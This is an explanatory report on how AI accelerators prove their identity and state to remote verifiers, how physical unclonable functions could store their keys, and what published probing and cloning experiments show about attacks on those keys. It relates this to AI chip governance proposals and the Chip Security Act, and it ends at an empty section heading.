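# Do attacks on physical unclonable functions threaten hardware attestation for AI chips?

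## What are chip attestation and physical unclonable functions?

Attestation lets a chip prove facts about itself, such as its identity or the software it is running, to someone who cannot inspect it in person. Several proposals for governing AI would apply it to AI accelerators, the specialised processors that train and run large models, so that a regulator or treaty body could check them remotely. However, the chip sits in its owner's building, and the owner may want to falsify its attestation.

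*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) covers attestation of a workload's measurements, such as its size or hours of operation, and of a chip's location, which could support export controls. The adversary may be a state. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips that need a licence to run, and the design is meant to withstand a state that possesses the chips and is openly trying to unlock them.

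Attestation depends on a secret inside the chip. One way to hold that secret is a physical unclonable function (PUF), a circuit whose output depends on random manufacturing differences, so each chip produces a different output. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) mentions PUFs as a possible technique for identifying governed chips, but notes that their security and feasibility need more research.

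### How a chip attests

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) describes the general attestation scheme for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets the internet's technical standards. NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI accelerator, follows much the same pattern. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the H100's attestation steps by intercepting calls in NVIDIA's software.

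The verifier, the party that checks the attestation, starts by sending the chip an unpredictable random number, called a nonce, which the chip must include in its signed reply. Without the nonce, an owner could record one honest report and replay it for years. According to Birkholz and colleagues, a matching nonce shows that the chip signed after the verifier sent the number, but the chip may have gathered the facts it signed much earlier.

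Next the chip assembles its report, which consists mostly of measurements. A measurement is a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a piece of firmware or a configuration, and changing a single bit of the input gives a different string. An H100 report contains 64 measurement records. The chip takes its measurements in stages as it boots. In the example that Birkholz and colleagues use, code in read-only memory measures the bootloader before starting it, and the bootloader measures the core of the operating system before starting that. Nothing measures the read-only code, so the verifier has to trust the manufacturer's claims about it. This code is the root of trust, the small part of a chip that everything else relies on.

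The chip then signs the report, including the nonce, with its attestation key. This key is the private half of a key pair. Only someone with the private key can make a signature, but anyone with the public key can check it.

A valid signature means little until the verifier knows whose key made it, and for that it depends on the manufacturer. A certificate is a signed statement that a certain public key belongs to a certain device. On the H100, five of them form a chain: one for the attestation key, one for the device's permanent identity, and three more leading up to a root certificate that NVIDIA signs itself. The verifier uses its own stored copy of the root, because a compromised driver could supply a fake one. It also asks an online service whether NVIDIA has revoked any certificate in the chain. (NVIDIA's verifier does all this before it requests the report, but the order makes no difference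 to the logic.)

Finally, the verifier downloads a signed list of the reference, or "golden," measurements for the driver and firmware versions in the report, and checks each reported measurement against it. A mismatch means that the chip is not in the expected state. Customers can run this check themselves or, as NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* explains, send the evidence to a service that NVIDIA operates.

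Suppose the owner has extracted the private key. The nonce check passes because the owner can sign any nonce as soon as it arrives. The certificates pass because they are genuine and NVIDIA has no reason to revoke them. The measurements pass because the owner copies the published good values into the report. The signature also verifies, but it no longer shows that this chip produced the report. Birkholz and colleagues therefore call the confidentiality of the signing key vital, and add that in many cases even the device's own user must be unable to extract it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that another chip could pose as the original in a location check, so the verifier would place the original somewhere it is not.

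### Fused keys and PUF-derived keys

Today's AI accelerators carry a secret called a fused key, which the manufacturer writes permanently into one-time-programmable memory during production. The key stays there for the life of the chip, even when the power is off. In *Physically Unclonable Functions for Secure IoT Authentication and Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity*, Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi (2026) give the standard objection that an attacker can recover a key from permanent memory by reverse engineering or physical attack.

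The factory is also a weak point. If a machine outside the chip generates the key and copies it in, the manufacturer has to protect the machine, the path to the chip and any copy left behind. Birkholz and colleagues observe that this protection tends to create the same problem again, because the keys that secure the process must themselves be installed securely.

Instead of storing a key, a chip with a PUF can regenerate it from the chip's own physical irregularities each time it is needed, use it, and erase it. According to *PUFs at a Glance* (Rührmair and Holcomb, 2014), the main security attraction is that the secret exists in an easily accessible digital form only for short periods. An attacker who takes such a chip apart with the power off finds no memory that contains the key.

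PUFs have a further advantage for attestation, because the chip can turn the PUF's output into a key pair and export only the public half at the factory, where the manufacturer certifies it. The private half then never exists outside the chip. The manufacturer still has to make sure that the public key came from the chip, because otherwise an attacker could substitute their own key and have it certified. Many PUF designs give up this advantage. Rührmair and Holcomb report that in the most popular arrangement the manufacturer reads the PUF during set-up and keeps a copy of the secret, then disables the access it used. They write that the two assumptions, easy access for the manufacturer and none for anyone later, "live in some tension".

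A PUF changes only how the chip keeps its key secret. The signature, certificates and reference values that a verifier uses are the same with or without a PUF, and so are the consequences if the key leaks.

### How memory cells make a fingerprint

The most common PUF uses a chip's existing static random-access memory (SRAM), the fast working memory found on nearly every processor. Each SRAM cell stores one bit in a pair of inverters, small circuits that output the opposite of their input. The inverters are wired in a loop, so each keeps the other's output fixed. The loop has two stable states, which represent 0 and 1.

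When an SRAM cell powers on, the processor has not yet written a value to it, so the cell settles to 0 or 1 on its own. Synopsys' *SRAM PUF*, a page from a company that sells the technology, explains that each of the cell's two inverters contains a transistor that starts conducting at a certain threshold voltage, and the one that conducts first determines the value. Designers make the two transistors alike, but manufacturing at this scale leaves small, permanent differences between them. A given cell therefore tends to settle to the same value at every power-up, and a few thousand cells together produce a pattern that no other chip shares.

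The pattern is mostly stable. In *Randomness in Integrated Circuits*, Holcomb (2007) explains that the mismatch between transistors, fixed at manufacture, gives the memory its identity, while noise at run time adds randomness. A cell with a large mismatch starts with the same value despite the noise, but a cell with closely matched transistors may start as 0 one time and 1 the next. Holcomb used both kinds of cell to get an identifier and random numbers from the same memory.

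The amount of noise depends on the memory and, above all, on temperature. In *Comparative analysis of SRAM memories used as PUF primitives* (2012), Schrijen and van der Leest tested seven types of SRAM from several vendors. They took a reference reading of each device at 20 °C, read it again under various conditions, and counted the bits that had changed. At 20 °C the average was between 2.8% and 4.8%, depending on the type. At −40 °C and 80 °C the averages ranged from 6% to nearly 15%, and the worst single result was 20.5%, at 80 °C. Changing the supply voltage by 10% in either direction made almost no difference. Two different chips of the same type disagreed in 45% to 50% of their bits, close to the 50% expected by chance. The wide gap between this figure and the noise makes it possible to recognise a chip. Schrijen and van der Leest worked for Intrinsic-ID, an SRAM PUF company, but later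 measurements by others agree with theirs.

Zeinzinger, Langer and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of SRAM PUF Temperature Susceptibility on Embedded Systems*, tested 14 specimens each of two closely related microcontrollers. Average noise was about 4% for both at 25 °C, but at 50 °C it was 5.4% for one model and 7.7% for the other. The highest single value was 11.4%. They point out that noise depends on the difference between the current temperature and the temperature at the factory when the reference was taken. They found no explanation for the difference between the two models, so a designer has to measure each memory.

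Their paper also explains that SRAM produces its fingerprint only when power returns after a full loss of power. On many microcontrollers, a reset leaves the memory powered, so its old contents remain. The firmware has to read the pattern early in the boot process, before anything else uses that memory, and then overwrite it so that no one can copy the fingerprint by reading the memory later.

### Turning a noisy pattern into an exact key

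A fingerprint that is 96% correct is enough to recognise a chip, but it can't be used directly as a signing key, because a key with one wrong bit produces signatures that no verifier will accept. The chip therefore needs a way to correct errors in the fingerprint without storing the correct version.

The usual method begins with enrolment, the first measurement of the PUF, normally at the factory. The chip uses this measurement to compute helper data, which it stores in ordinary memory and does not need to keep secret. At each later power-up, it combines the helper data with a fresh, noisy reading to recover the same key. Engineers call this method a fuzzy extractor.

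In a toy version with three memory cells, the secret is a single bit, 1, which the chip repeats three times as 111. At enrolment the cells power up as 101. The helper data has a 1 wherever these two strings differ, so it is 010. Months later, the chip powers up again and the third cell comes up wrong, so the reading is 100. The chip flips the reading wherever the helper data has a 1, which gives 110, and takes a majority vote to recover the secret bit, 1.

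| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret bit, written three times | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Response at enrolment | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Helper data (1 where the two rows above differ) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Later response, with an error in cell 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Later response after applying the helper data | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The helper data can be public because it does not reveal the secret if every cell is equally likely to prefer 0 or 1. Someone who reads 010 learns that the first and third cells agreed at enrolment and the second differed. The enrolled response was therefore either 101, which makes the secret 1, or 010, which makes it 0, and both are equally likely. The three cells held three bits of randomness, and the helper data revealed two, leaving one. If the cells favour one value, the two cases are no longer equally likely and the helper data starts to leak information about the secret.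 Some real memories are biased in this way, including one type that Schrijen and van der Leest tested, which came up with about 42% ones at every temperature. The usual remedy is to read more cells than the key needs and compress the corrected result into a shorter string.

The vote fails when two or more of the three cells err. If each cell errs independently 10% of the time, the vote fails with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8%. With five cells per bit, the probability drops to about 0.9%. Judging by the measurements above, a 10% error rate is pessimistic for a chip near its enrolment temperature and reasonable for one in unfavourable conditions.

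Even a 0.9% error rate per vote is too high for a real key. A 128-bit key needs 128 correct votes, and at that rate all of them would be correct only about one time in three. Simple repetition would need 31 cells per bit to bring the failure rate for the whole key below one in a million. That is nearly 4,000 cells, or about 500 bytes of memory. Practical designs use more efficient codes, though Zeinzinger and colleagues still put the usual size of an SRAM fingerprint in the hundreds of bytes.

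The error-correction margin has to cover the worst conditions the chip will operate in. Zeinzinger and colleagues built a small fuzzy extractor on 128 cells and enrolled it at 25 °C. With a tolerance of five wrong cells, it recovered the fingerprint at 25 °C but failed at 10 °C and 50 °C. With a tolerance of eight, it worked at all three temperatures, but the helper data in their unusual design grew from 81 KiB to 1,600 KiB. They concluded that conventional error-correcting codes were the better choice.

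### Weak and strong PUFs

Researchers describe every PUF in terms of challenges (inputs) and responses (outputs), which together form challenge-response pairs. A PUF with only one challenge or a handful is called weak, whatever its quality. An SRAM PUF has one challenge, which is switching on the power. *Using Preformed Resistive Random Access Memory* (Garrard, Hardy and colleagues, 2025) classes it as weak because its complete set of responses is no larger than the memory itself. Anyone who sees the output once has all of the PUF's responses. A weak PUF is therefore useful only as an internal source of keys, and its security depends on keeping the output inside the chip, even when an attacker has physical access to it.

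A strong PUF has so many possible challenges that nobody could try them all, and its responses are meant to leave the chip. The classic electronic example is the arbiter PUF. Two electrical signals race through a row of stages, and each bit of the challenge sets the path through one stage. A circuit at the end outputs a single bit according to which signal arrives first, which depends on tiny differences in delay that vary from chip to chip. An arbiter PUF with 64 stages has 2⁶⁴ challenges, and trying them all at a billion per second would take nearly six centuries.

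Such a PUF can identify a chip without a key. Rührmair and Holcomb illustrate this with a bank card. Before issuing the card, the bank sends its PUF many random challenges and records the challenge-response pairs in a secret list. When someone uses the card at a cash machine, the bank sends a few challenges from the list, checks the responses, and deletes those pairs so that an eavesdropper can't reuse them. The bank can tolerate a few wrong responses, so the card needs no error correction.

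More recently, researchers have tried to get large numbers of challenges from other kinds of memory. Garrard and colleagues built a PUF from two chips of resistive memory. Each response bit records which of two cells, one on each chip, has the higher resistance, so the number of possible comparisons grows with the square of the number of cells. With 4,096 cells per chip and eight levels of current, they counted about 80 million usable combinations after discarding unreliable ones.

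Weak and strong PUFs face different attacks. Against a weak PUF, the attacker tries to read the output inside the chip or make another chip produce the same output. An attacker seldom needs to look inside a strong PUF, because anyone holding the device can query it freely. The attacker instead collects a sample of challenge-response pairs and trains a program to predict the rest, which researchers call a modelling attack. Rührmair and Holcomb estimate that this takes between several hundred and a few million pairs, depending on the design. A modelling attack on an SRAM PUF would be pointless, since there are no further responses to predict. Some strong PUFs combine several internal signals before they produce a response, and reading those signals inside the chip would help an attacker.

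Weak PUFs matter most for attestation because the chip needs a key to sign its report. A successful modelling attack on an arbiter PUF is therefore no evidence that anyone could recover an attestation key from an SRAM PUF.

### What "unclonable" means

"Unclonable" means that nobody can deliberately manufacture a second chip that behaves like the first, because nobody controls the irregularities that produce the behaviour. Rührmair and Holcomb include the original manufacturer in this claim, whereas a factory can write the same fused key into as many chips as it likes. Schrijen and van der Leest make a more cautious and probably more accurate claim, that deliberately making a device with a given fingerprint is very hard, expensive and "economically not viable".

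A PUF can be unclonable even if an attacker can read its output. An attacker who reads a weak PUF's SRAM pattern once, and has the public helper data, can compute the key and use it in an ordinary computer program to sign reports as the chip would. Unclonability does not prevent this attack because the attacker does not need a second chip.

Even as a claim about copying, "unclonable" is weaker than it sounds. Rührmair and Holcomb observe that a copy only has to give the same responses as the original, not match it in full physical detail, and a weak PUF may have just one response. They cite an experiment in which researchers altered the cells of one SRAM chip until its power-up pattern matched another's. For a strong PUF, an accurate software model is as good as a physical copy to anyone who sees only the responses.

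Unclonability is separate from tamper sensitivity, though people often confuse the two. A PUF is tamper-sensitive if opening the chip disturbs it and so destroys the secret. Some PUFs may well have this property, particularly those built into a protective coating over the circuit, but a PUF can be impossible to copy and still keep working while someone examines it. Rührmair and Holcomb write only that many PUFs "have been assumed" to be sensitive to tampering, so the property needs evidence for each design.

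### Classes of physical attack

Researchers sort physical attacks by how far the attacker goes into the chip. An invasive attack touches or alters the circuit itself. The standard example is microprobing, which reads signals by making electrical contact with wires inside an opened chip. In a semi-invasive attack, the attacker opens the package and works on the exposed chip without touching the circuit, for instance with light. A non-invasive attack leaves the package intact. Many non-invasive attacks use a side channel, which is information the device leaks unintentionally through its power use, electromagnetic emissions or timing. Others disturb the chip's power supply or clock to cause an error the attacker can exploit.

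## Which keys would AI governance rely on, and how do today's accelerators store them?

Proposals for governing AI through chips rely on different secrets, and some need no secret inside the chip. For example, a stolen attestation key would defeat a location check but would do little to help someone forge an operating licence.

### Location checks

The United States restricts exports of its most advanced AI chips to China, but officials have no reliable way to learn where a chip ends up after it is sold. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes how to check a chip's location remotely by timing its replies.

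A landmark, which is a trusted server in a known place, sends the chip a challenge, and the chip signs a reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, each leg averages 5 milliseconds, so the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply, but this only makes the chip seem farther away. If the landmark is more than 1,000 kilometres from every restricted country, a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can't be in a restricted country.

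Internet traffic often takes much longer than the distance requires. IAPS puts the average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai at about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than the one between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. By the formula above, a 356-millisecond reply could have come from 35,600 kilometres away. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 kilometres apart, so a reply that slow can't rule out any location. The landmarks therefore have to be close to the chips, especially near borders. Kaliningrad in Russia is about 100 kilometres from Gdansk in Poland, and a signal in fibre covers that distance in half a millisecond.

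The verifier also has to choose a maximum signal speed. Radio and satellite links can carry signals faster than fibre, so the only limit no owner can exceed is the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. IAPS expects, based on its trials with real ping times, that a check using this limit would often fail to clear chips that are in the right place, perhaps more than half the time.

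Timing shows how far away the signer is, and the key shows that the signer is the right chip. IAPS explicitly assumes that the chip can keep its secret key from the adversary. An owner who extracted the key could load it into an ordinary computer near the landmark and send the chip anywhere.

Some attacks on location checks don't target the key. IAPS cites experiments in which added delays moved a device's apparent position by up to 1,000 kilometres, with a 74% chance of escaping detection. In other experiments it cites, control of a third of the landmarks moved the apparent position by about 700 kilometres. An owner could also lease a private fibre line, which is faster than the ordinary internet. IAPS estimates that this would cost $7,800 to $117,000 a month in the Gdansk example.

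These attacks do the most damage when the verifier wants to confirm that a chip is in a particular place. They matter less when the verifier only wants to know that the chip is not in China, because extra delay doesn't help the owner and a private line can't carry signals faster than the physical maximum the verifier assumes. To defeat this simpler check, the owner has to steal the key, take over a landmark, or find a flaw in the chip's software. Location checks for export control therefore depend heavily on the key.

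### Reports on workloads

The same kind of key would sign reports on what a chip has computed. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes how an AI developer could prove how much computation a training run used, or which dataset, without handing over the data. The training would run in a trusted execution environment, a part of the machine that the operator can't read or alter. Cloud companies already sell this, under the name confidential computing, to customers who don't want the cloud operator to see their data.

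NVIDIA's version needs an AMD or Intel main processor with matching features. NVIDIA's attestation service checks the GPU's signed report together with measurements from that processor, so a workload report depends on two device keys from two manufacturers. If the program that counts the computation runs on the main processor, an owner who has stolen that processor's key can fake the count without attacking the GPU. AMD's and Intel's keys both trace back to secrets fused into each processor.

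The machine also uses temporary keys to encrypt traffic between the processor and the GPU. It creates new keys for each session and destroys them when the GPU resets. These keys protect the customer's data and model, and they are not stored in fuses or a PUF.

The long-lived device keys protect the truth of the report. In the commercial setting, the customer wants an honest report, and the cloud company risks its reputation if it is caught forging one. A regulator would be using the report to check the machine's owner, who may gain a great deal from a false one.

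### Licences that expire

CNAS also proposes operating licences. A security module on the chip would let it run only with a valid licence, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. If an owner had acquired the chip illegally or refused a required check, the regulator would not renew the licence.

In the natural design, the regulator signs each licence with a private key that stays in its own offices, and the chip checks the signature with the matching public key. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* describes a design that works this way. Because the private key isn't on the chip, an owner who read every bit inside it still couldn't forge a licence.

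The chip still has to protect several non-secret things from alteration. If the owner can replace the public key with one of their own, they can sign their own licences. The serial number must be fixed because each licence has to name its chip, or one licence would unlock every chip. The chip also needs a clock, a counter or a fresh random number to stop the owner from reusing an old licence. The owner could also try to disable the circuit that checks licences, so the off-switch design includes many copies of the check spread across the chip.

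The device key matters again if the licence depends on evidence from the chip. IAPS discusses "region locking", in which a chip stops working, or loses some of its bandwidth to other chips, if nobody can verify its location. The regulator would then base its decision on a signed reply, and a stolen key would let someone obtain a genuine licence for a chip in the wrong country.

### A separate guarantee processor

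James Petrie and colleagues proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), which would move reporting and enforcement to a separate "guarantee processor" paired with each accelerator. This processor would monitor how the owner uses the accelerator and apply agreed rules. Both would be sealed in a tamper-resistant enclosure.

The guarantee processor needs a signing key so that outsiders can tell its reports from forgeries. It would also need a way to recognise its own accelerator, or an owner could attach it to an idle chip and do the real work elsewhere. The rules can be public, and a public key is enough to check updates to them, as with licences. So flexHEG needs roughly the same secrets as a workload report, but keeps them in a simpler chip that its designers can build for security from the start. A thief who extracted the signing key could report full compliance from any computer,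 whatever rules the real processor was enforcing.

### Where the proposals mention PUFs

Most governance proposals require a protected key but don't settle how the chip should store it. IAPS suggests that a Trusted Platform Module, a security component common in personal computers, might help store the key, and says that many cryptographic questions remain open.

AI governance proposals mention PUFs mainly as a way to tell chips apart. IAPS and others want a central registry that records each AI chip's buyer, location and an identifier such as its serial number. But a serial number isn't secret, and an owner could report one chip's number while using another. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* suggests using PUFs to identify chips but gives little detail. A registry could also identify each chip by recording the public half of the attestation key it already has.

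The other natural use of PUFs is provisioning keys at the factory. Under a treaty, a verifier in one country might have to rely on keys from a manufacturer in another, and would want assurance that the manufacturer had kept no copies. A PUF could help provide that assurance if the manufacturer never read it out during set-up. The verifier would still have to trust the manufacturer not to issue a certificate for a key that belongs to no real chip.

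| Proposal | Long-lived secret in the chip | What the secret protects | What a PUF could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | Device signing key | That the reply came from this chip | How the chip stores the key |
| Workload report | Signing keys in the GPU and the main processor | That the reported computation is true | How each chip stores its key |
| Expiring licence | None, if the regulator signs with its own private key | Not applicable | Nothing |
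| FlexHEG | Guarantee processor's signing key | That the reported compliance is true | How that processor stores the key |
| Chip registry | Device signing key or a PUF | That the chip matches its entry | Possibly the identifier itself |

### What NVIDIA publishes about its chips

NVIDIA stores its GPUs' attestation keys in fuses. Its *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes a private signing key that the factory fuses into each Blackwell GPU and that is never exposed to software, firmware or the host machine. NVIDIA calls this key the foundation of the attestation chain. A company white paper, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), also describes a key fused onto the GPU, and it covers both Blackwell and the previous generation, Hopper, which includes the H100.

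The H100 has separate certificates for its permanent identity and its attestation key, so the fused key is probably the identity key, which certifies the attestation key. Stealing either key would let an owner forge reports, but the identity key stays the same for the life of the chip.

If firmware never sees the key, a firmware bug alone shouldn't leak it. A dedicated circuit has to read the fuses and do the signing, so an attacker would need to get the key from the fuses, that circuit, or the wires between them. NVIDIA's two documents do not specify whether the fuses hold an encrypted key, which would matter a great deal to someone trying to read them directly.

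Nertney and Mandakolathur also list the attacks that confidential computing on these GPUs should withstand. These include software attacks, attacks on the cryptography, replay of old data and rollback to old software versions. They also include "basic physical attacks", in which an attacker inserts devices on the connections between chips to record the traffic. The GPU encrypts what it sends over those connections, so such a device would record only encrypted data. Their list excludes denial of service and "sophisticated physical attacks". They don't define "sophisticated", but opening the package and working on the chip itself would surely count.

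The white paper's passage on side-channel attacks uses the term more broadly than hardware security researchers usually do. It covers the small management computer on the server's motherboard, the debugging port, and counters that record the chip's performance. NVIDIA blocks or limits access to all of these in its confidential mode. The passage does not mention what an attacker could learn from the chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions.

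The older Hopper GPUs also don't encrypt the data they send each other when several work on one confidential job, whereas Blackwell GPUs do. Large training runs depend on the links between GPUs, so a verifier would have to treat a report from a cluster of H100s with more caution.

NVIDIA designed the feature for cloud customers, and governance would require more of it. CNAS distinguishes three kinds of adversary, a classification IAPS also uses. Minimally adversarial owners, such as American technology companies under domestic regulation, spend little on attacks and badly want to avoid discovery. Covertly adversarial owners, such as shell companies that smuggle chips, will spend more but still want to hide their attacks. Openly adversarial owners, such as hostile states, will spend heavily and don't mind being discovered.

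NVIDIA's published threat model seems adequate for the first group. It offers no assurance against the other two, since either could pay a laboratory to open a chip. CNAS similarly wrote that makers of commercial products do not typically design them to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access, and estimated that leading firms could close this gap with 18 months to four years of work.

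### NVIDIA's own location service

NVIDIA already uses these keys for something close to governance. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mostly rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use a tool called Fleet Intelligence. The tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American agency that enforces export controls. NVIDIA introduced it in 2025, and it covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs.

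Fleet Intelligence is a program that runs on the customer's server and sends data about the GPUs to NVIDIA. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), location is inferred from this data and from communication delays. NVIDIA says the tool checks the GPUs' integrity through the same attestation service that its confidential computing customers use. Because the owner controls the server, they could in principle falsify anything the program reports except what the GPU itself has signed. A smuggler would have the most trouble faking the signed data, which depends on the fused key.

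The signed part is also missing for many chips. *NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence*, a guide by the software vendor Saturn Cloud, lists Hopper among the generations the tool can monitor, but lists only Blackwell and its successor, Vera Rubin, for attestation. This leaves out the H100, a Hopper chip that vendors in Shenzhen were openly selling, according to a New York Times report cited in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The limit comes from the service, not the hardware, since the H100 can sign attestations and researchers have demonstrated location checks on it.

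### Other vendors and commercial PUFs

Google's position is different because it owns most of the accelerators it designs. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* cites a Reuters report in which two sources say that Alphabet, Google's parent, tracks the location of its Tensor chips across its data centres to guard against theft. CNAS adds that Google remotely checks that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. Google is both owner and verifier, so it has no reason to attack its own keys. Its practice shows that remote checks work at scale, but not how well they resist attacks by a chip's owner.

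Caliptra, an open design for a root of trust that AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA started together, can combine the two ways of storing a secret. A chip that includes it keeps its device secret in fuses in scrambled form and unscrambles it with a second key each time it boots. The company building the chip can wire that second key into the circuit or take it from a PUF. If the key comes from a PUF, an attacker who had read the PUF would still need the contents of the fuses.

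PUFs are sold commercially, mostly in smaller and cheaper chips. Synopsys licenses its SRAM PUF to chip designers, and NXP builds one into some of its microcontrollers. AMD includes a PUF in some of its programmable chips to protect the other keys the chip stores. Putting a PUF in an accelerator would therefore be a fairly ordinary engineering decision, especially for AMD.

### Which attacks matter for which design

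Attacks that read a PUF's power-up pattern or exploit its helper data threaten only chips that derive a key from a PUF. NVIDIA describes its signing key as fused, so these attacks would reveal nothing about it. Judging whether the fuses are easier or harder to read than a PUF requires separate evidence.

A key must leave storage to be used. Whether it came from fuses or a PUF, it ends up in the same sort of signing circuit, and an attacker who can recover it from that circuit's power use or emissions doesn't need to attack the storage. Neither does an attacker who can make the chip sign a false measurement without learning the key. A regulator's choice between fuses and PUFs would therefore affect only part of the risk. For licences the choice hardly matters, because the attacker has to defeat the licence check itself.

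### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act may be the first law to rely on any of this. Eight House members from both parties introduced it on 15 May 2025, and Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced a Senate version the same month. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) described the House bill as requiring chip makers to build location verification into their chips before exporting them. The original bill gave companies 180 days to comply.

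Critics thought that much too short. Major chip architecture changes usually take two to three years, Transformer reports, and in July 2025 industry groups asked Congress for a full review of technical feasibility first. Petrie, the flexHEG researcher, replied that NVIDIA's own documentation shows the necessary key is already in the chips. If he is right, the work is mostly in firmware and servers, and could take as little as six months by one IAPS estimate. Faster engineering wouldn't address the commercial objection that foreign customers may distrust chips that report to Washington and buy from Huawei instead.

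The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. The text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The department chooses the mechanism, and its options include location checks by ping and periodic visits by auditors. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that the text, unlike the rules for nuclear inspections, does not require random or short-notice visits, so owners could move incriminating items off-site before the auditors arrive.

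The department must use techniques "feasible and appropriate on such date of enactment", which probably rules out a PUF that no accelerator yet contains. If the department chose ping-based checks, it would therefore have to rely on the keys that chips have now, which in NVIDIA's case are stored in fuses.

That same month the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which NVIDIA is a member, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and physicist, co-sponsored the bill. In November he told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA representatives had said in technical discussions that the company could implement the safeguards, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The representatives never put this in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

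Foster's account is one side of a private conversation, but other evidence supports it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes NVIDIA as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop", and NVIDIA decided to require Fleet Intelligence less than three weeks after Foster's account appeared. But a feasible check may not be secure. The tool could catch a careless smuggler and still fail against one who had extracted a key, and neither Foster nor the industry association was addressing that risk.

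The bill's prospects then improved quickly. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signalled support for a group of chip export bills that committee members wanted in the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Five days later, the House text of the defence bill included the Chip Security Act and two other bills restricting exports of chips and chipmaking equipment. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), summarising a Bloomberg report, described Congress as on track to pass the new controls within days, but they were not yet law as of 8 December 2026.

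## What have physical probing and imaging of PUFs shown?

The main argument for using a PUF instead of a fused key is that an unpowered chip holds no key to read. Since 2011, researchers have tested that argument by opening chips and reading or copying the PUFs inside, usually while the chips were powered on.

Most methods for probing and imaging PUFs come from failure analysis, the work chip makers do to find faults in their own products. Failure analysts need to see inside working chips, and several companies sell equipment for this, including cameras that pick up the faint infrared light of switching transistors, lasers whose reflections vary with the voltage at the point they hit, and focused ion beams that can cut a single connection. Analysts often work from the back of the chip, because layers of metal wiring cover the front and silicon lets infrared light through.

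Chip makers name their manufacturing processes by a length in nanometres (nm). A smaller number means a newer process with smaller transistors, which are harder to image. The PUF experiments below used chips made on 600 nm to 28 nm processes, while AI accelerators now use processes of 5 nm or less.

### Early results, 2011 to 2013

The earliest of these experiments, from 2011, attacked a ring-oscillator PUF, which contains loops of inverters that switch back and forth at slightly different speeds. Each response bit records which of two loops is faster. Mispan, Halak and Zwolinski, in *A Survey on the Susceptibility of PUFs*, describe a test version with nine oscillators on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the buyer can configure. The attackers opened the package, measured electromagnetic emissions at the back of the chip, and recovered all eight response bits.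 Eight bits is far too short for a key, so the experiment showed only that the attack works in principle.

The best-known result, cited by Rührmair and Holcomb, is the SRAM chip copied in *Cloning Physically Unclonable Functions* (Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues, 2013). The team believes it was the first physical clone of a PUF. They attacked an SRAM PUF that they had set up themselves on the ATmega328P, a small, cheap microcontroller made on a process of about 600 nm. They learned the chip's power-up pattern from the light its transistors gave off, then used an ion beam to alter transistors in a second chip until it produced the same pattern. The second chip's memory still worked normally.

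Mispan and colleagues consider this kind of cloning uneconomic for low-value devices, but an AI accelerator costs tens of thousands of dollars, so this is little reassurance for AI chips. An attacker who wants an attestation key can also skip making the copy, which was the harder part of the attack, because the power-up pattern and the helper data are enough to compute the key.

*Invasive PUF Analysis* (Nedospasov, Helfmeier and colleagues, 2013), by much the same team, showed a quicker way to get the pattern in the same year. The team used a laser to warm the transistors from the back of an opened chip. The heat creates a tiny voltage, which changes the current the chip draws. The change depends on whether a cell holds a 0 or a 1, so a scan produces a picture of the memory's contents. A single scan covered about 500 bytes of SRAM on the ATmega328P and about 900 bytes on a related chip with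 a process of about 300 nm. For comparison, Synopsys says its SRAM PUF can produce a 256-bit key from 1,024 bytes of memory.

The attack needs a chip that is at least partly powered, with its clock stopped. Nedospasov and colleagues again set up the PUFs they attacked, using microcontrollers with no special protection. They also imaged memory inside a commercial Infineon security controller, but that memory was not a PUF.

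An attacker could also deliberately damage a chip to erase its fingerprint. Mispan and colleagues describe a study of a commercial 8-kilobyte SRAM chip in which stressing chosen transistors for a long time changed the value a cell usually took at power-up. The chip's owner would gain little from this, because a chip that has lost its key can't attest to anything.

### Timing the inside of an arbiter PUF

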